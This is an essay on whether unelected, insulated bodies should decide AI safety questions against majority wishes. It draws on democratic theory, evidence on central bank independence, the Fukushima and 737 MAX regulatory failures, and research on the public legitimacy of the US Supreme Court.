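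Somebody could instead defend judges' use of majority voting with Condorcet's jury theorem. If the members of a group judge independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than the average member. Nine judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time will reach the right answer about 73 per cent of the time. But 435 legislators, the number in the US House of Representatives, would reach it about 98 per cent of the time even if each were right only 55 per cent of the time. As Waldron points out, this defence of courts has to compete with a similar defence of legislatures. The 98 per cent figure is an overestimate, though, because legislators who follow their party are not judging independently.

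Waldron would give great weight to evidence that courts were clearly better at working out what rights people have, but he finds only assertions that they are. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, replies that judicial review can be justified even if courts are no better at this. Fallon would let both the legislature and the courts veto laws that might reasonably be thought to violate fundamental rights. Criminal trials favour the defendant because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, and a second veto favours the protection of rights in the same way. The analogy applies to AI safety only where one kind of mistake is clearly worse. Releasing a dangerous model may be irreversible and a few months' delay usually isn't, but delaying a model that speeds up medical research can also lead to deaths.

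Rosalind Dixon argues that people persuaded by Waldron should still distinguish strong judicial review from weak review, in which the legislature can reinstate its law by ordinary means. She thinks weak review can improve outcomes, though how much depends on a country's record.

Waldron's objection also depends on fair elections, a working legislature and a public that mostly takes rights seriously. He directs it at courts that set aside laws made by elected legislators, and leaves open how far it extends to disputes about what officials do under those laws. A regulator that blocks an AI model under a statute overrules public opinion but not the legislature. This distinction matters less if the statute is so vague that the regulator has to make the main choice itself.

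### Citizens in the driver's seat

The philosopher Thomas Christiano also begins with equality, but derives a limit on majorities from it. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, argues that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see. People disagree about justice, and their limited experience biases their judgement. An equal share in collective decisions is a form of equal treatment they can recognise even when they lose. This gives a majority's law its authority over those who voted against it.

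The majority loses its authority when it plainly denies somebody's equality, for example by barring an innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Christiano would let a court strike down such a law, provided that courts reliably identify such laws and leave others alone. He isn't sure that American courts do. He also finds it hard to see how giving power to an even smaller minority would reliably protect a minority from the majority.

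In a later paper, *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, Christiano (2015) writes that citizens are "in the driver's seat" if they choose society's aims and how to trade one against another, while experts faithfully work out how to achieve them. He once thought it enough that the experts did pursue those aims. Another philosopher, Snježana Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens also need good reason to believe the experts are doing so, and a way to respond when they stop believing it. Citizens don't have to master the science, because rival parties and other experts have an interest in exposing serious errors.

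For frontier models, a legislature would decide how much risk to accept for what benefits, and an insulated body would estimate whether a particular model exceeds that limit. This division fits Dahl's argument well, since in his example it would leave the choice between nuclear strategies to the public and the estimate of the probabilities to experts. But legislators often write phrases such as "unreasonable risk" into law, and whoever applies that phrase has to decide how much safety is worth giving up for how much benefit.

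### Binding oneself and binding others

One reply to Waldron is that an insulated body only enforces what the people decided earlier. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) popularized the comparison to Homer's Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks. The crew were right to refuse when he begged them to release him.

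Stephen Holmes, in his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, added that binding rules can make a people more powerful. A nation with no settled rules for elections and lawmaking would have to argue about those before it could decide anything else.

But the people who made the rules are often dead. Thomas Jefferson held that the earth belongs to the living, and in 1789 he calculated that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. James Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones did. Holmes sides with Madison because a generation that inherits working institutions can spend its time on other things.

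Elster himself retreated from the comparison with Ulysses, accepting in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the makers of constitutions are often trying to bind other people. Waldron adds that the comparison works against a temporary aberration, such as a panic, but not when people have changed their minds about a question on which reasonable people differ. And if the original promise was vague, the judges who interpret it are doing more than enforcing it.

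Public outcry in the week after a regulator withdraws a popular AI assistant may resemble Ulysses begging to be untied from the mast, but an opinion that most people still hold after three years of evidence and debate does not. Precommitment is therefore a better argument for making a majority wait than for denying it the final say. Jefferson's complaint is much stronger against a body that a constitution or treaty protects than against one that rests on an ordinary statute.

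### Referees and editors

John Hart Ely's *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) defends courts' power to overrule majorities without claiming that judges have better values than voters. Ely, an American constitutional scholar, compared a court to a referee, who enforces the rules regardless of who wins. He argued that courts should step in when those in power block the ways voters could replace them, or when prejudice shuts a minority out of politics.

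Waldron accepts that unelected institutions may have a role in protecting minorities who face prejudice of this sort. But he warns that a group isn't entitled to special protection just because it always loses, citing Bolsheviks in the United States as an example. Someone therefore has to decide which losing groups have been wronged and which have only been outvoted. Ely's critics, among them Laurence Tribe, objected that this can't be done without the value judgements Ely hoped to avoid.

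Ely's argument could justify insulating a decision to stop a government from using AI to rig an election. It doesn't cover an order to withdraw a model because it might help somebody make a biological weapon. Such a model may be very dangerous even when the political process is working normally.

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that elected politicians deliberate badly when popular passion, moral posturing or sectional interests dominate an issue. He would give some of these issues, such as criminal sentencing and the drawing of electoral boundaries, to commissions at arm's length from politicians. In his view, the people control government as authors when they vote, and as editors when they challenge particular decisions and get them changed. An unelected commission can therefore still be under popular control if people can effectively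 contest what it does.

Citizens do not all have equal power to contest decisions, however. When defenders of courts say that suing is another way for citizens to take part in politics, Waldron replies that it is "undisciplined by the principles of political equality". Everyone gets one vote, but people with money and lawyers get more chances to challenge a decision. An AI company can challenge an order against its model far more easily than millions of slightly worried people can challenge a decision to allow it. Pettit's defence therefore depends on who can contest a decision in practice, and on whether a successful challenge changes anything.

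### Do people who know better have a right to rule?

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) agrees with Plato, more than most democrats do, that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are. He thinks democracy's value lies in more than its fairness, because tossing a coin would be just as fair and cost much less. But he denies that knowing better gives anyone the right to give orders, an inference he calls the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

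Estlund argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept. He excludes some objections, such as those of people who think their own race should rule. But people can reasonably doubt any proposed list of the wise, so no such list can justify giving its members more power. Majority rule is controversial too, but he argues that it doesn't fail the same test because a majority rules over a minority on one decision at a time, whereas unequal votes formally and permanently put some people under others.

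Estlund tests this on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. A good education probably helps people govern, so the proposal is harder to dismiss than Plato's. His main objection is that educated people may also share biases, perhaps from their class or race, that cancel out the benefit. People could reasonably suspect this even if they couldn't prove it.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that citizens can object to an ignorant or malicious electorate just as a defendant can object to being convicted by an ignorant or malicious jury. Under his competence principle, nobody should be subject to high-stakes decisions that others make incompetently or in bad faith. One of his proposals would let everyone vote but allow a council of people with proven knowledge to veto laws, though not make them. He would adopt such a system only if it worked better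 than democracy.

Bleeding Heart Libertarians published an excerpt from the book as *Judgments of Superiority* (2016). In it, Brennan responds to Christiano's charge that disregarding a democratic law means "treating myself like a god or the others like children". Brennan thinks that such arguments about what an act expresses carry little weight. Some people may judge certain matters better than others, and saying so need not insult anybody.

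He has a point about insult, but that doesn't settle how to choose the competent. *Authority and Expertise* argues that obeying an expert helps only if people can tell what the expert requires more easily than they can judge the matter themselves. In a divided society, different citizens would have reason to follow different experts. This is a bigger problem in politics than in chemistry, where few people dispute who the chemists are. AI safety lies somewhere in between, because leading researchers openly disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. A second worry is what happens once the competent hold power. Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* defends democracy on the practical ground that widely dispersed power is harder to capture.

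Elected legislators can also satisfy much of the competence principle by delegating decisions to experts. Parliaments let medicines regulators approve drugs without giving pharmacologists extra votes. Because the regulators' authority comes from the law that set them up, this arrangement avoids Estlund's fallacy of inferring authority from expertise.

### When other people bear the risk

So far the argument has been about who decides for a group that lives with the result. A majority has a weaker claim to gamble with the lives of people who said no or had no vote.

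Waldron distinguishes people who lose a vote from people whose rights are at stake in it. He argues that tyranny of the majority is a danger when these are the same people, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of black legislators. If an AI model would endanger everyone about equally, the outvoted are not a separate group of victims, because members of the majority are risking their own lives too. An outvoted minority has a much stronger complaint if the danger falls mainly on its own region or group.

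A rule that nobody may put others at risk without their consent would forbid driving a car or flying a plane over a town. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a less drastic test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also works to that person's advantage. Ordinary traffic can pass this test because nearly everyone gains from roads. A 1 per cent chance of killing the whole population for the sake of faster economic growth is harder to defend to somebody who would happily do without the growth. Christiano holds that a majority loses its authority when it takes away someone's vote. That limit could naturally be extended to a majority that imposes such a risk, but Christiano himself lists only democratic and liberal rights and an economic minimum.

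Insulating a country's AI safety decisions from its voters takes no vote away from foreigners, because they never had one. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no single state can govern nuclear weapons democratically, because their use would affect people far beyond its borders who should also have a say. An AI model that could cause a worldwide disaster raises the same problem. Christiano thinks majority rule suits groups whose members have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. He would, for now, settle matters between countries through fair negotiation by governments that represent their people.

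Future people cannot vote, consent or negotiate. Arguing on their behalf is also philosophically difficult, because large policies change who is born. Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people who grow up in a damaged world may owe their existence to the reckless policy that damaged it, and so cannot say that it left them worse off. He thought such a policy could still be wrong. In the case of extinction, future people would never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether that wrongs anyone.

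Even with these puzzles unsolved, it is hard to believe that 51 per cent of one country's voters may permit any danger, however great, to anyone. But a limit on what a majority may allow doesn't settle who should enforce it. Foreigners and future people did not choose the members of a national safety board either, and the law may require the board to consider only the home population. Parliaments, courts or an international treaty might protect outsiders better.

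The history of nuclear weapons gives some reason to doubt that less democracy would help. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes how secrecy during French nuclear tests in Polynesia contributed to the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians. It blames a lack of accountability and concludes that starting a nuclear war "cannot be the one decision we exempt from the people's right to rule".

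The argument also doesn't justify every restriction, since a ban can harm outsiders too. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 10 million people, mostly abroad, but would also lead to treatments that save 50,000 lives, also mostly abroad. The accident risk amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, so blocking the model would lead to more deaths on average than releasing it. But releasing it would expose millions of people to a risk of catastrophe that they never accepted. A government has to consider the people abroad whichever way it decides, but that doesn't settle what it should do. A government also can't justify a ban as protection from grave danger if the ban's real purpose is to protect jobs or spare people offence.

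### Delegated power or permanent power

Most of these arguments allow or support a body that decides independently under a law the legislature can change. Dahl objected to giving power away permanently, and Christiano lets experts choose the means while citizens choose the aims. Pettit's commissions remain open to challenge. The precommitment argument also supports such a body, as long as the body only delays the majority and doesn't block it permanently. None of these arguments gives the body a right to continue after the legislature withdraws its mandate.

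Brennan's principle could support more permanent rule by experts. If a council of experts really did govern better, the less competent public would have no obvious right to take power back. Concern for future people can support the same conclusion, since living voters cannot speak for people not yet born. Both arguments therefore face the objections that nobody has a reliable way to choose such rulers and that only a revolution could remove them.

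A mandate can also be revocable in law but very hard to revoke in practice. If a legislature leaves a body's unpopular orders in place for years, the body's defenders may argue that the people have tacitly consented. Waldron rejects that argument for constitutional courts, because amending a bill of rights typically takes more than a simple majority. The argument is more plausible for a body created by ordinary law. But where a repeal has to pass two chambers and survive a president's veto, most voters may want it for years without getting it, so the legislature's inaction is poor evidence of their consent.

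## Do insulated bodies make better decisions?

The case for insulated bodies depends heavily on the claim that they get better results than politicians would. Economists have tested this claim on central banks for more than thirty years, because nearly every country has one and statistical offices publish inflation figures every month. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines do work closer to stopping a dangerous AI model, but the evidence on them is thinner, and much of it comes from inquiries into disasters.

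### Independence and inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen rich countries. Inflation tended to be higher and more erratic where politicians controlled the central bank. Growth and unemployment were much the same whether or not they did, so independence did not seem to harm the economy.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They rated 16 features of each bank's statute from 0 to 1. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a term of under four years scored 0. Among the 21 industrial countries, those with higher overall scores tended to have lower inflation. This wasn't true of the 51 developing countries, but inflation there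 was higher where governors changed often. Many governments had probably ignored the statute and replaced governors who resisted them, though some governors may also have lost their jobs because inflation was high.

Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that economists had misread the correlation between central bank independence and low inflation. Banks and other lenders lose from inflation, so where they have political influence, they press for low inflation and an independent central bank, then defend the central bank when its decisions become painful. A country that copied the law granting independence without having such defenders would gain little.

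Posen could not measure this influence directly, so he built an index from four features of a country. He reasoned that banks act together more easily if the same firms do several kinds of financial business, and that they support the central bank more strongly if it doesn't also supervise them. He also expected them to have more influence in federal states and in legislatures with few parties. In 17 rich countries between 1950 and 1989, a rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

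The index is a rough proxy, and a federal state may have low inflation for reasons unrelated to bankers. But Posen also cited evidence that reducing inflation caused at least as much unemployment where central banks were independent, and apparently more. If that is right, independence harms some people while benefiting others.

Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies. They found clear signs of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, but also a genuine effect of independence on inflation. Nagel (2026), in *Central bank independence*, reviews later work that tries to separate cause from correlation, and concludes that most of it still finds an effect, though often a smaller one. Nagel heads Germany's central bank and has an obvious interest in the answer, but he also reports results that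 complicate his conclusion, including one study that found the effect only in developing economies and another only in advanced ones.

### Before and after a reform

Newer studies compare the same countries before and after a change in the law. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) follows 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and counts 348 reforms that made central banks more independent and 95 that made them less so. Inflation averaged about 10 per cent in the years before countries' largest reforms and 5 per cent in the years after. That simple comparison overstates the effect of independence, because inflation fell in most of the world over the same decades. Using a more careful model, the paper estimates that moving from the least independent quarter of central banks to the most independent quarter eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points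 in advanced economies and 10.3 in developing ones.

The large effect in developing countries conflicts with the earlier result of Cukierman and colleagues. This may be partly because people need years to decide whether to believe a new law. In a European Central Bank working paper on 155 countries (2025), large reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline, and reforms had larger effects in countries that had not reversed earlier ones.

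Garriga found in *Central Bank Independence in the World. A New Dataset* that the choice of countries also matters a good deal, after adding almost 100 that previous studies had usually overlooked. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the overall quality of a country's institutions was associated with good performance, while central bank independence made no significant difference. Most rich countries had made their central banks fairly independent by then, so independence varied less and any effect was harder to detect. But the result also fits Posen's suspicion that something else about a country produces both independence and low inflation.

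Elected governments can beat inflation too. In *The fallacies of central bank independence*, Forder (2022) gives the examples of Margaret Thatcher in Britain and François Mitterrand in France. Americans usually credit Paul Volcker, the independent chairman of the Federal Reserve, but President Carter appointed him.

If central bank independence does help, most of the features researchers use to score it seem to add little. In a later speech, *When central banks buy bonds*, Posen says that only two of them predict inflation: whether the government can fire the governor without cause, and whether it can force the bank to buy government bonds directly.

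### Measuring political pressure

A government can pressure a central bank without changing any law. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) searched country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for signs of such pressure. About 10 per cent of the banks faced it in an average year, including some with strong legal protection, and the politicians nearly always wanted looser monetary policy. In *De Facto and de Jure Central Bank Independence*, Binder (2024) reports that about 39 per cent had faced pressure at least once since 2010. Inflation was higher where there was pressure.

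Drechsel, in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count more than 800 personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 in about five years and Bill Clinton had six in eight years, according to Maryland Today's *UMD study presidential pressure on Fed boosts inflation down the road*. A meeting isn't necessarily pressure, so to help identify pressure in the data, Drechsel used the well-documented episode in which Nixon pushed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to ease policy. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 per cent over the following decade without raising output. The method relies heavily on one president, although Drechsel finds that pressure also added to inflation in other periods.

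Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks since 2000. Based on news reports, they judged 50 of the changes to be political, 45 of them in emerging markets. After a political change, interest rates fell and inflation rose, but the economy grew faster for a while. So politicians may benefit from interfering, contrary to Drechsel's finding for the United States. Forecasts of long-term inflation rose only when the new governor held unorthodox views, by roughly half a percentage point to one point within two years.

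Bolhuis and colleagues found almost no relationship between a central bank's legal independence and how often politicians replaced its governor for political reasons. SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government grants independence by law, then tries to regain control by appointing friendly governors. As with the European regulators that Maggetti studied, the law is a poor guide to who actually controls the institution.

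### Turkey's three dismissals

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey has long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. Changes to the law in 2018 let him dismiss central bank governors by decree, and he dismissed three in under two years. He removed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 after Çetinkaya resisted rate cuts, and Murat Uysal in November 2020 after the lira slumped. He fired Naci Ağbal in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main interest rate to 19 per cent. Ağbal's successor began cutting rates that September, when inflation was already near 20 per cent.

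| Month | Main interest rate (%) | Official annual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 19 | 16 |
| December 2021 | 14 | 36 |
| October 2022 | 10.5 | 85.5 |
| May 2023 | 8.5 | 40 |
| May 2024 | 50 | 75 |

Some of this inflation would have happened anyway. Turkey imports most of its energy, and world energy prices rose sharply after the pandemic and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The government also raised the minimum wage by about half in January 2022. But Brazil faced many of the same shocks, and its inflation peaked at about 12 per cent. Brazil had given its central bank formal independence in February 2021, and the bank raised its main rate from 2 to 13.75 per cent in a year and a half. Comparing two countries can't show how much of Turkey's inflation came from the dismissals, but such a wide gap is hard to explain without the rate cuts and the accompanying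 collapse of the lira.

After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials with conventional views, who raised the rate to 50 per cent. Inflation rose again at first, partly because of a weaker lira and higher taxes, and was still about 31 per cent at the end of 2025.

### The nuclear regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off its power. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

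The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. According to the commission, both the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this but did not require it to. Power companies had more expertise than their regulator and used it to weaken or delay new rules. The agency also failed to pass on emergency measures that the United States had required of its own plants after the September 2001 attacks. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

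The commission called for a new regulator independent of other ministries, the power companies and politics. In September 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority, with five commissioners who are appointed with parliament's consent and serve fixed terms. The law limits its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. Many of the first staff came from the old agency, so the change was incomplete.

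The new authority has been willing to keep a reactor shut down. In November 2024 it refused to let one at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first such refusal under the rules adopted after the accident. But no comparable tsunami has struck a Japanese nuclear plant since 2011, so nobody knows whether the new safeguards would be enough.

The pressure on the old agency came from a ministry and an industry that wanted the plants to keep running. The public was not demanding weaker tsunami defences, so protection from public opinion would not have helped the agency much.

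### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. The manufacturers still pay these employees.

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down if a single sensor indicated it was pointing too high. Bad sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

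A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would react to MCAS and had withheld important information from the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the FAA did not hear of it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected.

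The crashes had other causes besides the delegated checks. The design was poor, and the airlines' pilots knew little or nothing about MCAS before the first crash. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

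Elected politicians had encouraged this closeness. Mukunda (2026) recounts in *AI has no future without credible regulation* that Boeing lobbied for a more relaxed FAA. A few weeks before the first crash, Congress passed a law that pushed the agency to delegate more. In this case, weak insulation from politicians gave the industry another way to influence its regulator. In 2020, after the crashes, Congress instead gave the FAA more control over who may act on its behalf at Boeing.

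### How common is capture?

Inquiries follow disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often regulators favour the firms they oversee. Better evidence comes from settings where different officials make comparable decisions.

Federal and state supervisors in the United States take turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often, although both applied the same rules. States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures. The study found no sign that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks. Their leniency seemed to come mainly from concern for the local economy, and partly from having fewer resources.

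Job prospects do seem to matter elsewhere. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Restrictions on taking industry jobs might reduce this favouritism, but would not reduce a bank supervisor's sympathy for a struggling town.

### The cost of excessive caution

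A regulator can also do harm by refusing too much. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined the statistical standard for approving drugs in the United States. A conventional trial allows a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. A stricter standard keeps out more ineffective drugs but also rejects more that work. The study used data on the harm each disease causes to find the standard that would minimise the expected harm from both mistakes combined.

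For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between about 24 and 28 per cent. The usual standard is therefore far too strict for these patients, who have little to lose from trying a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best threshold was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent, so the usual standard is slightly too lax. In practice, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this standard flexibly and often accepts weaker evidence for deadly diseases.

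People also die when regulators take too long to approve useful drugs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has agreed to deadlines for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that later proved unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA economists disputed their data. So industry fees sped up the FDA's decisions and, by Philipson's estimates, improved them, but the deadlines may have led to some careless approvals.

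The FDA's caution about approving drugs more likely comes from political pressure than from insulation, since the president can dismiss the agency's head at will. The victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, while people who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Officials with better protection from politicians might approve more drugs.

### From inflation to rare catastrophes

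A central bank that performs badly produces bad inflation figures within a year or two. Athanasopoulos and colleagues could use more than 5,000 annual observations of inflation. No comparable data exist for disasters that may happen once in a century or never.

Suppose a strict regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe at 0.2 per cent a year, while a lax one lets it rise to 1 per cent. The chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe is 96 per cent under the strict regulator and 82 per cent under the lax one. After 20 such years, an observer who started out thinking the regulator was equally likely to be strict or lax should put the chance that it is strict at only 54 per cent. The odds that it is strict would reach ten to one only after nearly 300 years without a catastrophe.

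Central banks also face more predictable political pressure than safety regulators do. Politicians nearly always want lower interest rates, so the designer of a central bank knows which pressure to guard against. A safety regulator may face demands to approve a product one year and to ban it the next. Safety mistakes can also be irreversible, as with a nuclear meltdown, while a central bank can reverse a mistaken rate rise a few months later.

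The estimates of several percentage points less inflation are therefore almost no help in predicting how many AI accidents an insulated body would prevent. The evidence on what makes independence work is more useful. A good statute did little where governments could replace the people in charge, and Posen's work suggests that a body also needs organised supporters. Central banks have the support of the financial industry. AI companies are the best-organised group with a stake in AI safety decisions, but they would often be the ones bound by those decisions. Mukunda argues that they should back a strong, insulated regulator anyway, because they need the public's trust. Some are already lobbying for regulation, while others are fighting it.

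If a legal reform takes ten years to have its full effect on a central bank, a new AI safety body may have to make its most important decisions long before it has earned a reputation for sticking to its decisions.

A safety body's performance is easier to judge from its handling of warnings than from its record of disasters. Japan's nuclear safety agency had known about the tsunami risk for about five years before the Fukushima accident, and the FAA had an estimate of future 737 MAX crashes months before the second crash. Aviation and nuclear regulators already collect reports of near misses, and outsiders can check what a regulator did with them. Outsiders can also detect excessive caution if the regulator publishes its reasons for refusing each product and later compares them with what happened in countries that allowed it.

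## How do insulated bodies win and lose public acceptance?

A safety body that handles warnings well will still have to give some orders that most people dislike. Whether those orders last depends partly on whether people still accept its right to decide. Courts rely on this acceptance more than most institutions do. Alexander Hamilton called the US Supreme Court the least dangerous branch of government because it needs Congress for money and the president to enforce its rulings. Dodson (2025), in *The Supreme Court and Public Opinion*, argues that the Court therefore has to win voters' affection to stay independent of both. Political scientists have surveyed opinion about the Court for decades, and much of the detailed evidence on how acceptance grows and shrinks comes from their work.

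### A reservoir of goodwill

In *A Systems Analysis of Political Life* (1965), the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution has been doing. Diffuse support is attachment to the institution itself, and Easton compared it to a reservoir of goodwill that helps people put up with decisions they oppose. Pollsters measure specific support by asking whether people approve of the way a court is doing its job. They measure diffuse support by asking, for example, whether it would be better to do away with the court if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with.

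James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira explain in *Citizens, Courts, and Confirmations* (2009) how a court can keep its diffuse support after an unwelcome ruling. Most Americans learn early in life that courts are fair and stand apart from ordinary politics. They pay the Supreme Court little attention until there is a controversy, when news coverage features robes, marble columns and talk of precedent. These symbols remind people of what they learned, so a citizen can hate the ruling and still have their belief renewed that judges are different from politicians.

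The theory passed a hard test in December 2000, when the Court stopped the Florida recount and so made George W. Bush president. Gibson, Caldeira and Lester Spence surveyed Americans soon afterwards and found no sign that the Court had lost legitimacy, although many Democrats thought the ruling unfair.

If this theory is right, new institutions are at a disadvantage. When Gibson, Caldeira and Vanessa Baird compared high courts in several countries in 1998, older courts tended to have more diffuse support, apparently because years of satisfactory decisions gradually build loyalty. A new regulator has no record of past decisions, and few people learn at school to revere regulators.

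### When disagreement drains the reservoir

Bartels and Johnston (2013), in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*, found that people who believed the Court's politics differed from their own thought it much less legitimate. Earlier studies had compared liberals with conservatives, assuming that everybody saw the Court as conservative. Bartels and Johnston asked people how they saw it, and some thought it moderate or even liberal. Their work helped to challenge what Johnston, Hillygus and Bartels (2014), in *Ideology, the Affordable Care Act Ruling, and Supreme Court Legitimacy*, describe as the received wisdom that the Court's legitimacy hardly depends on its policies.

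A single survey can't show whether people distrust a court because they think it leans the other way, since those who already distrust it may assume that it does. Bartels and Johnston also ran an experiment that supported their survey finding, but such experiments usually measure immediate reactions, not lasting ones. Gibson and Michael Nelson repeated the analysis in 2015 with different data and found that ideology mattered far less.

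Better evidence came from a ruling in June 2012, when Chief Justice John Roberts, a conservative, cast the deciding vote to uphold President Obama's health care law. News reports soon suggested that he had changed sides for political reasons. Dino Christenson and David Glick interviewed the same people before and after the ruling. In *Chief Justice Roberts's Health Care Decision Disrobed* (2015), they found that the Court gained legitimacy among people who now saw it as closer to their own views and lost it among those who saw it as further away. Hearing about the reported political motive also reduced the Court's legitimacy. Because gains and losses can cancel out, a steady national average doesn't prove that unwelcome rulings do no harm to the Court's legitimacy.

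Some people also accept an insulated body because they misjudge how closely its decisions match public opinion. Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022), in *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, asked people how they would decide the cases before the US Supreme Court. From 2020 the Court was much more conservative than the public, but many people underestimated this, which made them less willing to change the institution.

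### The abortion ruling

In June 2022, the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in 1973 (*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*). Gibson had expected most rulings to do no lasting damage. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson 2024) compares five national surveys that used the same three questions about diffuse support. The table shows the share of respondents who gave unsupportive answers to all three.

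| Survey | No supportive answers (%) |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | 31.5 |
| December 2020 | 31.4 |
| March 2021 | 25.5 |
| July 2022, just after the ruling | 45.0 |
| February 2023 | 40.7 |

The damage lasted more than half a year. The small improvement between the last two surveys may be due to chance. Each survey had different respondents, so the figures can't show who changed their minds. The 2023 analysis covers only 919 people.

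Gibson also looked for signs of recovery. In July 2022, people who knew a lot about the ruling based their view of the Court heavily on it. By February 2023, the extra weight that well-informed people gave the ruling had shrunk by about two-thirds. Belief in the rule of law, open-mindedness and a preference for liberty were by then much better predictors of support for the Court than opinions about the ruling. This fits an older hypothesis that people who value democracy gradually return to supporting its courts after a shock. Gibson couldn't confirm the hypothesis because nobody had measured those values right after the decision.

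A research team led by Matthew Levendusky did follow the same people over time. The team interviewed about 1,200 eligible voters in each of three swing states, in eight waves from 2020 to 2023, and also drew on 18 national surveys going back to 2005, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Politicians in Robes'* (2024). For most of that time, party loyalty had only a weak effect on opinions of the Court's legitimacy. In 2022 Democrats came to see the Court as less legitimate and Republicans as more so, and the gap remained in 2023. Knowledge of the Court and belief in democratic values no longer protected its legitimacy as they once had. This is compatible with Gibson's result, since people who value the rule of law may think better of the Court than others do but worse of it than they used to.

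National trust in the Court fell from 68 per cent in 2019 to 46 per cent in 2022, but the abortion ruling can't explain the whole drop. Approval in Gallup's polls had already fallen from 58 per cent in 2020 to 40 per cent in September 2021, after a conservative justice had replaced a liberal one and the Court had let a strict Texas abortion law take effect. Appointments to the Court and the general direction of its decisions probably mattered too.

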